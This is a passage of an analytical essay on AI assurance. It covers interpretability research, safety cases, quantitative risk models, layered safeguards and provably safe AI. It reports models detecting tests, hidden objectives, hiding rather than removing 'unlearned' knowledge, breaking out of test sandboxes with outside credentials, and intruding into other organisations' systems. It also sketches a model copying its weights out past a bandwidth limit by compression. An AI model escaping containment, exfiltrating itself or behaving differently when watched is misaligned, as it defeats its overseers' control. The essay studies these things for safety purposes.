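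Anthropic published supporting evidence in November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but promoted the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing one fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

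Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. This would be a real gain for assurance because an explanation in terms of neurons describes the deployed network itself, whereas a claim about a replacement model has to allow for uninterpreted error terms.

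*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because most neurons could have a describable function even if almost nobody knows how they work together.

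The number of neurons involved is one reason to side with Hilton on the larger question. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, presents neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models by keeping only the strongest neurons for each word or word fragment and allowing the prediction error to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. If 2% of those 286,000 were as obscure as the least understood neurons in Cammarata's sample, about 5,700 unexplained neurons would contribute to each word or fragment.

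The connections between units are a separate problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with perfectly labelled features, a network has to pass them all through a space with fewer dimensions than features. Features that never occur together in the data can therefore have strong connections that look meaningful but do nothing or do harm. An engineer would probably want to ignore these connections, but an unusual input might activate both features at once, and then the connection would matter.

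testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a similar point in reply to Goodfire, which is that people took up this research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A label based on a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. KataGo's networks had years of heavy use before anyone found the ring attack, and labels drawn from those games might well have looked complete.

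### Look-ahead in a chess network

Russell co-authored *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), an interpretability study of whether the network in the chess program Leela considers future moves or only recognises promising positions. Leela normally combines the network with a conventional search, so the researchers switched the search off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

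The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers can test whether a particular square matters. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original. The most revealing square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Copying its activations in one layer typically had an effect comparable to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most important unrelated square, the equivalent fall was to 37%. A simple program could also predict the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

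So the network does look ahead in at least some positions, although nobody programmed it to. This is evidence against a sweeping version of Russell's suspicion that networks learn only patchworks of rules, and it shows that researchers can work out part of what happens inside a black box. It doesn't show how often the network looks ahead, because the puzzles were ones that it had solved and in which it was likely to look ahead.

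Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network's failures. They read off its top-ranked move after every layer and found 8,648 puzzles where the right move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead machinery was working normally, but the last layers shifted the choice towards safer-looking moves. In 97% of these cases, the network estimated higher winning chances after the right move than after the one it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted the preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

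Finding a good mechanism is not enough to make a safety case. If researchers found a circuit in a language model that detects dangerous requests, and showed that it worked, they would still have to show that nothing later in the network overrides it.

### How understanding can shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues made the most direct attempt to turn this kind of understanding into a guarantee. They trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention layer and no other substantial component. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

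Checking every input proves the exact accuracy but is infeasible for larger networks, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. They found that the networks use a simple method. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the next lower integer, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 12, 50, 7, 30, nearly all the weight goes to 50.

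This explanation reduces the number of cases a computer must check from 17 million to a few hundred thousand. The order of the numbers barely matters, so a proof can assume the worst order without losing much accuracy. The output is a weighted blend of contributions from each number, so if the network is right on every simpler input made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must be right on the full input too. In the example, the simpler inputs contain 50 and 30 with either 12 or 7, but not both.

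To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues replaced parts of the network with approximations based on their explanation and assumed the worst case for whatever the approximations left out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best bound from the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |

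More understanding made the proofs shorter, and the proofs with more accurate approximations gave tighter bounds. This also makes proofs a demanding test of an explanation. A researcher can explain a network convincingly while leaving out something important, but in a proof they have to count whatever the explanation omits as a possible failure.

The bounds are modest. The middle proof shows only that the network is wrong at most 4.7% of the time, almost 60 times its actual error rate. By the rule of three, 64 random tests without a failure would support the same limit with 95% confidence and take much less work. Unlike the tests, the proof gives certainty, but for this network the understanding achieves little that testing couldn't. Such understanding could help more with failures too rare for testing to measure, but no one has yet produced a bound tight enough to be useful there.

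The bounds get worse in larger networks because small approximation errors add up. If 100 parts of a network could each shift the result by up to one point in either direction, and the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around ten points. But a proof has to allow for 100 points unless someone can show why the shifts cancel. Errors can also grow as one layer's output becomes the next layer's input. When Gross and colleagues approximated four matrices that the network multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so they had no useful bound. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation.

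Two years later, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reported that these proof methods still work only on small models. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a larger model, the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and the proof covers 1,280 prompts. But Somani first had to alter the model and replace the relevant attention with short programs, concluding that "we must build the object we can verify". For a similar task with brackets, a version extracted from the unaltered attention heads was exact only if it kept all 144 of them. The result supports designing networks differently more than it offers a way to certify existing ones.

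Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that are right in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has since made progress on such estimates. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a statistical description of all the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculate how each layer changes it. They never run an individual input through the network. On networks with four hidden layers, this method beat ordinary sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

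A claim about one-in-a-billion failures would need work in this direction. But the main results are for networks with random weights and random inputs, and training gives a network structure that this kind of calculation may miss. The calculation also produces an estimate, so a regulator would need a reason to trust it.

### Detectors and guarantees

Interpretability can be useful without proving anything. In a game that Anthropic organised, one group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams tried to identify it. Three succeeded, using tools that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed.

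Newer tools seem to make this easier. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. AI agents investigating the same misaligned model were better at finding the root of the problem when they used this method, even though they never saw the training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

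The unlearning result is strong evidence against a safety claim, like a failed test. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence in favour of one. Suppose one in ten models has a hidden goal, and an audit catches 95% of them without any false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal and the audit misses five. It passes 905 models in total, so the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden goal is

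$$\frac{5}{905} \approx \frac{1}{180}$$

Cutting the chance from one in ten to one in 180 is well worth doing, but cutting it to one in 100 million would require the audit to miss no more than about one hidden goal in 11 million.

Researchers would also have to measure how often an audit misses hidden goals. By the rule of three, an audit has to catch all of 60 planted goals to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 5%. Showing a miss rate of at most one in 11 million would take more than 30 million models with planted goals. Even then, planted goals might be easier to find than goals that arose by accident or that a capable model had reason to conceal.

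A guarantee avoids this calculation because it covers everything within its assumptions, including failures nobody has thought of. Interpretability research has so far produced guarantees only for tasks like finding the largest of four numbers.

### What researchers expect from interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability research in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his remark that people's lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He hoped for something like a brain scan that could reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power before a model's release, and set a goal of reliably detecting *most* model problems by 2027. Such a detector would make AI much safer, but would not provide the guarantee Russell wants.

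Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current methods leave too much unexplained, that they can't easily show deception is absent, and that more capable models may be harder to read. Nanda doesn't conclude that companies should stop. He thinks no method, including behavioural testing, is reliable enough by itself, and he wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence.

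Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott were harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also from May 2025. They argued that a complex system may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of research on neurons and circuits had produced little of practical use. Hendrycks prefers to work from the top down, finding and controlling broad patterns of activation that correspond to concepts such as honesty, much as psychologists study minds without tracking every brain cell.

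Their argument about length is a good reason to doubt that we can understand a whole model, but a weaker reason to doubt that we can prove one property of it, because a safety claim can be far simpler than the system it describes. The two-line proof about the altitude network did not require explaining what each hidden unit was for. But no one has found comparable shortcuts for large language models, and the trouble Gross and colleagues had with small errors adding up suggests that such shortcuts may be rare.

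The main corporate teams have since become less ambitious. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team kept the larger aim for longer, but on 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its priorities had also shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

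Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text will catch less, and the company needs to find out why its models have misbehaved. This suggests that companies don't expect to fully explain their models in time for the next few releases, which is enough to support Russell's weak claim. It doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, and Cammarata has moved the other way, from long-standing pessimism to optimism.

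### Use in release decisions

Anthropic used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 had done suspiciously well on tests for misaligned behaviour, and the company wanted to know whether this was because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found activations that represented this recognition and suppressed them. Misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to 8%. Nanda cites the work in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as one of the examples that influenced him.

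Anthropic released the model anyway. No developer appears to have approved or rejected a model mainly because of interpretability findings. In the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, researchers used interpretability to correct a misleading test result, which they could not easily have done by testing the model's behaviour alone. The corrected figure still does not measure how often the model would fail in everyday use, because the test scenarios were artificial and suppressing those activations may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

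## Safety cases and risk models for systems that are not understood

A developer who can't explain a network can still argue that a particular use of it is safe by combining test results, any interpretability findings and the barriers around the model. Such an argument is usually presented as a safety case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, safety engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, argue that every step should be deductive, so that if the narrower claims are all true, the broader claim must be true.

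### A sketch of one case

Suppose a company wants to use a new model internally for six months. One danger is that the model copies its own parameters to an outside computer, where nobody could switch it off. The company claims that this can't happen, on three grounds:

1. The parameters fill 2,000 gigabytes.
2. Data can leave the servers only through one outgoing connection.
3. That connection carries at most 10 gigabytes a day.

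The evidence for the three claims is the size of the file, an inspection of the network and a test of the hardware that enforces the limit. If the claims are true, at most 1,830 gigabytes can leave in 183 days, so no complete copy gets out, and we can conclude this without knowing what any parameter does.

A reviewer then looks for defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby's term for reasons to doubt the case. The model might compress its parameters to a quarter of their size and still work nearly as well, and a copy could then leave in 50 days. The company would have to cut the limit to 2 gigabytes a day. An employee might also carry a copy out on a disk, which would make the second claim false. A finished case has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

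A full case covers many such dangers. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that a developer describe the whole system, including the people who supervise it, and list the outcomes that must not happen. The developer then argues that no single part will cause these outcomes, and then that the parts won't cause them together. The paper's example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe is 0.1% per deployment, which is 100,000 times Russell's limit if the deployment lasts one year.

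### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds and compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | Claim about the model | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards | The robber is an infant |
| Control | It couldn't cause one with the safeguards in place | The robber is in jail |
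| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but won't | The robber doesn't steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser says it is safe | The head of the security firm says so |

An inability argument needs very little understanding of the network, because it only has to show that there are things the model cannot do, without explaining how the model works. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from nuclear power. The best answer to the fear that a power reactor could explode like an atomic bomb is that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material, which is a much stronger argument than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely.

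To make the argument for a model, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists strategies the model or its users could use to cause the catastrophe. It then designs safe "proxy tasks" that anyone carrying out those strategies would have to be able to do. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. If the model still fails at the tasks, it presumably can't carry out the strategies.

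The argument needs the word "presumably" because it assumes that the red team has thought of the strategies that matter, that the extra training brings out what the model can do, and that nobody will later find a much better way of using it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, such as evidence that the model fails even at much easier versions of the tasks.

They rate this kind of argument as strong and practical, but hard to extend to more capable systems. A model that could do half of an economy's mental work could probably also earn money and copy itself on the internet, so its developer could no longer claim that it was unable to do either.

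The inability argument no longer holds for some harms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company still argues inability for novel weapons, with "some uncertainty", because the model can't replace the rare experts such a project needs. For known weapons, it has to rely on control. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it.

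Control arguments don't require much understanding of the model either. A red team tries to get past the safeguards, on the assumption that the model or its user is trying to cause harm by the best available strategy. The argument is only as strong as the red team's attacks, which is a growing problem as models become better than people at finding weaknesses.

Opacity matters most for trustworthiness arguments, because the developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use. The developer could try to show that the model isn't merely pretending to share its developer's aims, or that it internally represents its own actions as harmless. Clymer and colleagues examine both approaches and expect them to need fundamental research advances. Arguments that defer to an adviser face the same problem, because someone must first show that the adviser is trustworthy.

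### What safety engineers find missing

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) compares AI companies' safety frameworks with an eight-step process for developing flight control systems. In the first five steps, engineers describe the system's task and surroundings, identify hazards, set safety requirements and check that these deal with the hazards. These steps are hard for a general-purpose model because its maker doesn't know what customers will use it for. The next two, specifying how the system works and verifying it, are hard because nobody knows how a trained network works. The eighth is the safety case.

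Developers have only black-box methods such as random tests and red-teaming, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to "deliver very low confidence". When the tests reveal a problem, companies mostly adjust the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. They recommend separate, verified guards, like the simple monitor that checks the runway steering network.

Their history of aviation also weakens the case for Russell's emphasis on understanding. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify the software against its requirements. They trace the software-related accidents, including those of the 737 MAX, to steps that come before verification. A complete explanation of a network would make verification easier, but those earlier steps, which are the most error-prone, would still have to be done.

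The position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues for assuring the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". It notes that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a guarantee for a network on its own. The approach is harder to apply to a company that sells the same model to millions of customers, because each use would need its own safety case and most customers could not write one.

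### How doubts add up

We can only be as confident in a deductive argument as we are that all its claims are true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a case that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that don't exist yet, so the case relies on the claim that a new type would be noticed and the model taken offline within seven days. That claim depends on three narrower ones, including that monitoring would detect the attack within a day.

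For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.43$$

Four further claims, which justify the steps of the argument, lower the confidence to about 0.2. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each claim, which is valid even if the claims are related. The doubts about the first three claims are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other four bring the total above 1, so the guaranteed confidence is zero.

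To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be only 70%. A case with 100 components would need 99.95% confidence in each, a level that is hard to imagine for a claim such as "our red team found every strategy that matters".

If the company doubts its monitoring, it should assess how much harm an undetected attack could do, but it can't easily do that for a type of attack nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on the ability to recover.

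Even 95% confidence would be far too little for a limit like Russell's. Suppose a company is 95% sure that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in 100 million, and that if the argument is wrong, the risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about

$$0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005$$

or one in 20,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. This is the point that Ord and his co-authors made about particle colliders.

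Barrett and colleagues used seven components that were all necessary, which is the worst arrangement, and they accept that other structures might do better. If two independent arguments support the same claim and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is only 4%. But two arguments about the same model often share an assumption, such as that the model did not detect that it was being tested, and both can fail if that assumption is false.

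### Putting numbers on AI risk

A safety case doesn't have to estimate how often harm will happen or how bad it will be, so Touzet and colleagues argue that it can't replace a risk model. A risk model traces how a hazard leads to harm and estimates the likelihood of each step. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine such estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. In AI, the guarantees are harder to provide than the estimates because the models are opaque, and Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI whose safety can be proved.

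Several groups have tried to supply the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers assessors a workbook for finding hazards, tracing their consequences and recording the reasons for each judgement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt at numerical estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelling nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

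For each kind, they multiplied four factors:

$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attacks per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage}$$

In a hypothetical example, if 50 gangs each made 40 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeeded, and each success did $400,000 of damage, the yearly loss would be $40 million. If AI raised all four factors by half, the loss would be about $200 million.

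Murray and colleagues first estimated the factors for a world without useful AI, using police, industry and press data. The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities that an attacker completes each step, such as getting in or taking control of the right machines, given that the previous step worked. They then linked the factors to two benchmarks of hacking skill and asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.

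Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part, and they considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. A computer turned the answers into probability distributions. It then repeatedly drew a value for each factor from one expert's answers and multiplied the values. The spread of the results represents the experts' combined uncertainty.

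That spread was very wide. A minority of very high results pulled the average above the middle half of all the results. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

Human experts are slow and expensive, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. They compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were close to the humans', but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The two groups' predicted increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. In two of the other scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI *reduced* the risk, partly because their ranges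 were narrower than those in the original data.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope publishing the numbers will help experts find where they disagree, and it does seem useful for that. But cybercrime is unusually easy to model because there are thousands of past attacks to count. A model of losing control of AI would have no starting figure for any of its factors. If four factors were each wrong tenfold in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 10,000, which is the ratio between the loosest reactor limit and Russell's.

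### What developers publish

AI companies mostly describe the risk in words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. Two of these are that the models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects most of their behaviour without the company knowing. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

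The "very unlikely" claim has four supports, two of which the report words as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and the tests of their behaviour. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%. If each figure were an independent chance that one safeguard had failed, the chance that all four had failed would be

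$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.35 \times 0.35 \approx 0.005$$

or one in 200. If all four lines of evidence shared one blind spot, they would be worth little more than the best of them, and the figure would stay near 20%. The difference depends on how far the evidence overlaps, and the words don't settle that.

By the start of September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the August report, it attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the company again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials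 from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

The improvement is large, but neither the 3.1% nor the word "low" can be compared with a limit of one in 100 million. The percentage measures a minor violation under artificial conditions, and the change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimated risk doubled or that it rose 1,000-fold. Anthropic could reply, as the NRC did about sabotage, that it has no basis for a number. That would be a reasonable defence of the wording, but Anthropic would also be conceding Russell's weak claim.

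Outside review has been limited too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that they relied solely on the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. Clymer and colleagues recommend a more adversarial process, in which independent experts write a "risk case" against the system and a regulator weighs it against the developer's safety case.

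AI rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois also don't require companies to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below a stated limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, asks for models of the most serious risks but accepts estimates in words rather than numbers, according to Touzet and colleagues. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's will do the same from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

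### Whether layers of safeguards can reach a threshold

Companies usually accept that each of their safeguards is imperfect and rely on having several. The arithmetic looks encouraging. Suppose a model that tries to escape has to get past four safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability

$$0.01^4 = 0.00000001$$

or one in 100 million, which is Russell's number. With one attempt a year, four mediocre safeguards would meet his limit.

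Now suppose that one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that defeats all four, as with the diesel generators that shared contaminated fuel. The probability becomes

$$0.001 + 0.009^4 \approx 0.001$$

The risk is now 100,000 times as high, although each safeguard is as good as before. Adding ten more safeguards with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven AI safety techniques across seven ways they could fail, to see how much their failures overlap. It points out that techniques with identical weaknesses would together protect no better than one alone. A model that can tell when it is being tested can pass behavioural tests and also mislead an audit that relies on its behaviour. A monitor built from a similar model may miss what the first model gets wrong.

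Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Their usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests. The false belief that the tests were isolated therefore affected the containment, the decision to run without safeguards and probably the models' own restraint. The same outside partner built the tests in all four incidents. The company's first search for such cases, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of 481 million found no others of similar severity.

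Safeguards that work on different principles should share fewer weaknesses. The limit on outgoing data in the sketch above doesn't depend on the model's intentions or on another model's judgement, much as the magnetic backup at Sizewell B doesn't depend on software. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't assume that different components fail independently. They think diversity almost certainly makes a system safer, but that it gives little confidence about how much safer.

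Engineers could test the safeguards together instead of multiplying separate figures for each. By the rule of three, showing that an attempt gets past all of them at most one time in 1,000 takes 3,000 attempts without a success, which is feasible for a company. This would be enough to meet the 0.1% threshold of Clymer and colleagues if the model made one serious attempt per deployment, but not if it made 100. Testing to Russell's limit would take 300 million attempts. The red team's attempts would also have to be as good as the model's own, and if the model is better at hacking than the team, the team would need the model's help to design them.

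## Guaranteed safe AI and the limits of formal proof

A mathematical proof would avoid this problem because it covers every attempt, including those no red team has thought of. Formal verification means proving that a system has a precisely stated property, with a computer checking each step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper that Russell, Bengio and Tegmark co-wrote, proposes basing AI safety on such guarantees. David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting.

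The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Under the paper's definition, the specification should also reflect the level of risk society accepts, and the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

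Engineers need a world model because most safety requirements concern outcomes. They could prove from a chatbot alone that it never prints a certain word, but whether its medical advice injures someone also depends on the patient.

The paper explicitly allows the network to remain uninterpretable, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification. Checking each output is therefore a third option, which weakens Russell's premise that the maker must either understand the system or do more testing than is possible. The paper proposes modelling the world instead of the network because the world may be simpler. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a network that plays chess well is far more complicated. Chess is a favourable example, though, because most of life lacks complete rules.

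### A tank with a pressure limit

Suppose a neural network controls the flow of gas into a tank, and the pressure at the end of every minute must be at most 10 bar. Each minute, the network chooses a valve setting *u* between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). A fully open valve adds 2 bar a minute, and customers draw off between 0.5 and 1 bar a minute. If *p* is the present pressure and *d* is the amount drawn off, the world model is

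$$p_{\text{next}} = p + 2u - d, \qquad 0.5 \le d \le 1$$

The model doesn't say how likely each value of *d* is, so the verifier has to assume the worst one, 0.5.

At 9.4 bar, the network proposes a setting of 0.7. The pressure could then reach 9.4 + 1.4 − 0.5 = 10.3 bar, so the verifier rejects the setting and a simple backup closes the valve. The verifier would have accepted a setting of 0.5, because the pressure could then have reached only 9.9 bar.

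Closing the valve lowers the pressure by at least 0.5 bar, so a safe setting is always available. If the tank starts at or below 10 bar, it therefore stays within the limit as long as the model is right, whatever the network proposes. Advocates call a checker like this a gatekeeper. It resembles the monitor that takes over from the runway steering network.

The guarantee depends on the world model. If a blocked pipe cut demand to 0.1 bar, the approved setting of 0.5 would take the pressure to 10.3 bar. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

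$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A year has 525,600 minutes, so with an ε of one in a million per minute, the formula guarantees only a 59% probability of a safe year. To bring the yearly risk down to Russell's one in 100 million, ε would have to be about two in 100 trillion per minute. By the rule of three, establishing that from records of demand alone would require about 300 million years of records, as long as it would take to test the whole system.

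The proof has moved most of the difficulty from the network to the model, but that can still be a large improvement. Physical facts, such as the width of a pipe, may justify the model far better than past records do. A mechanical relief valve can protect the tank when the model is wrong, and the engineers can keep the same model when they replace the network.

### Weak and strong guarantees

The paper ranks the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

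| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | 1: people judge safety by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few narrow properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
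| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold within the model |

A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. If nobody can interpret the simulator, a level 9 proof that a plan is safe in it would not show that the plan is safe in the real world.

The paper says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but its definition also accepts estimates that become correct only with more and more computation. Nora Ammann, a contributor to the paper, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (January 2025), but acknowledged that people can't trust any particular estimate of this kind, because the search may have missed a whole type of failure. A system could therefore be "guaranteed safe" under the definition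 even if regulators had no number they could rely on.

### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). They wanted hardware such as sensors, memory chips and processors to come with proofs, based on physics, that it meets its specifications and reveals any tampering. Engineers would combine these components into larger systems, each with a proof that relies on the proofs of its parts.

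A good reason to include hardware in a proof is an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in the neighbouring rows change. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there, so the attack can defeat a program that has no bugs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes this plan but describes its own approach as one part of a portfolio, alongside testing and interpretability. It also says there may be other routes to a quantitative guarantee. It therefore allows for ways to show that a system is safe without a proof, whereas the 2023 title implies that any system without one is uncontrollable.

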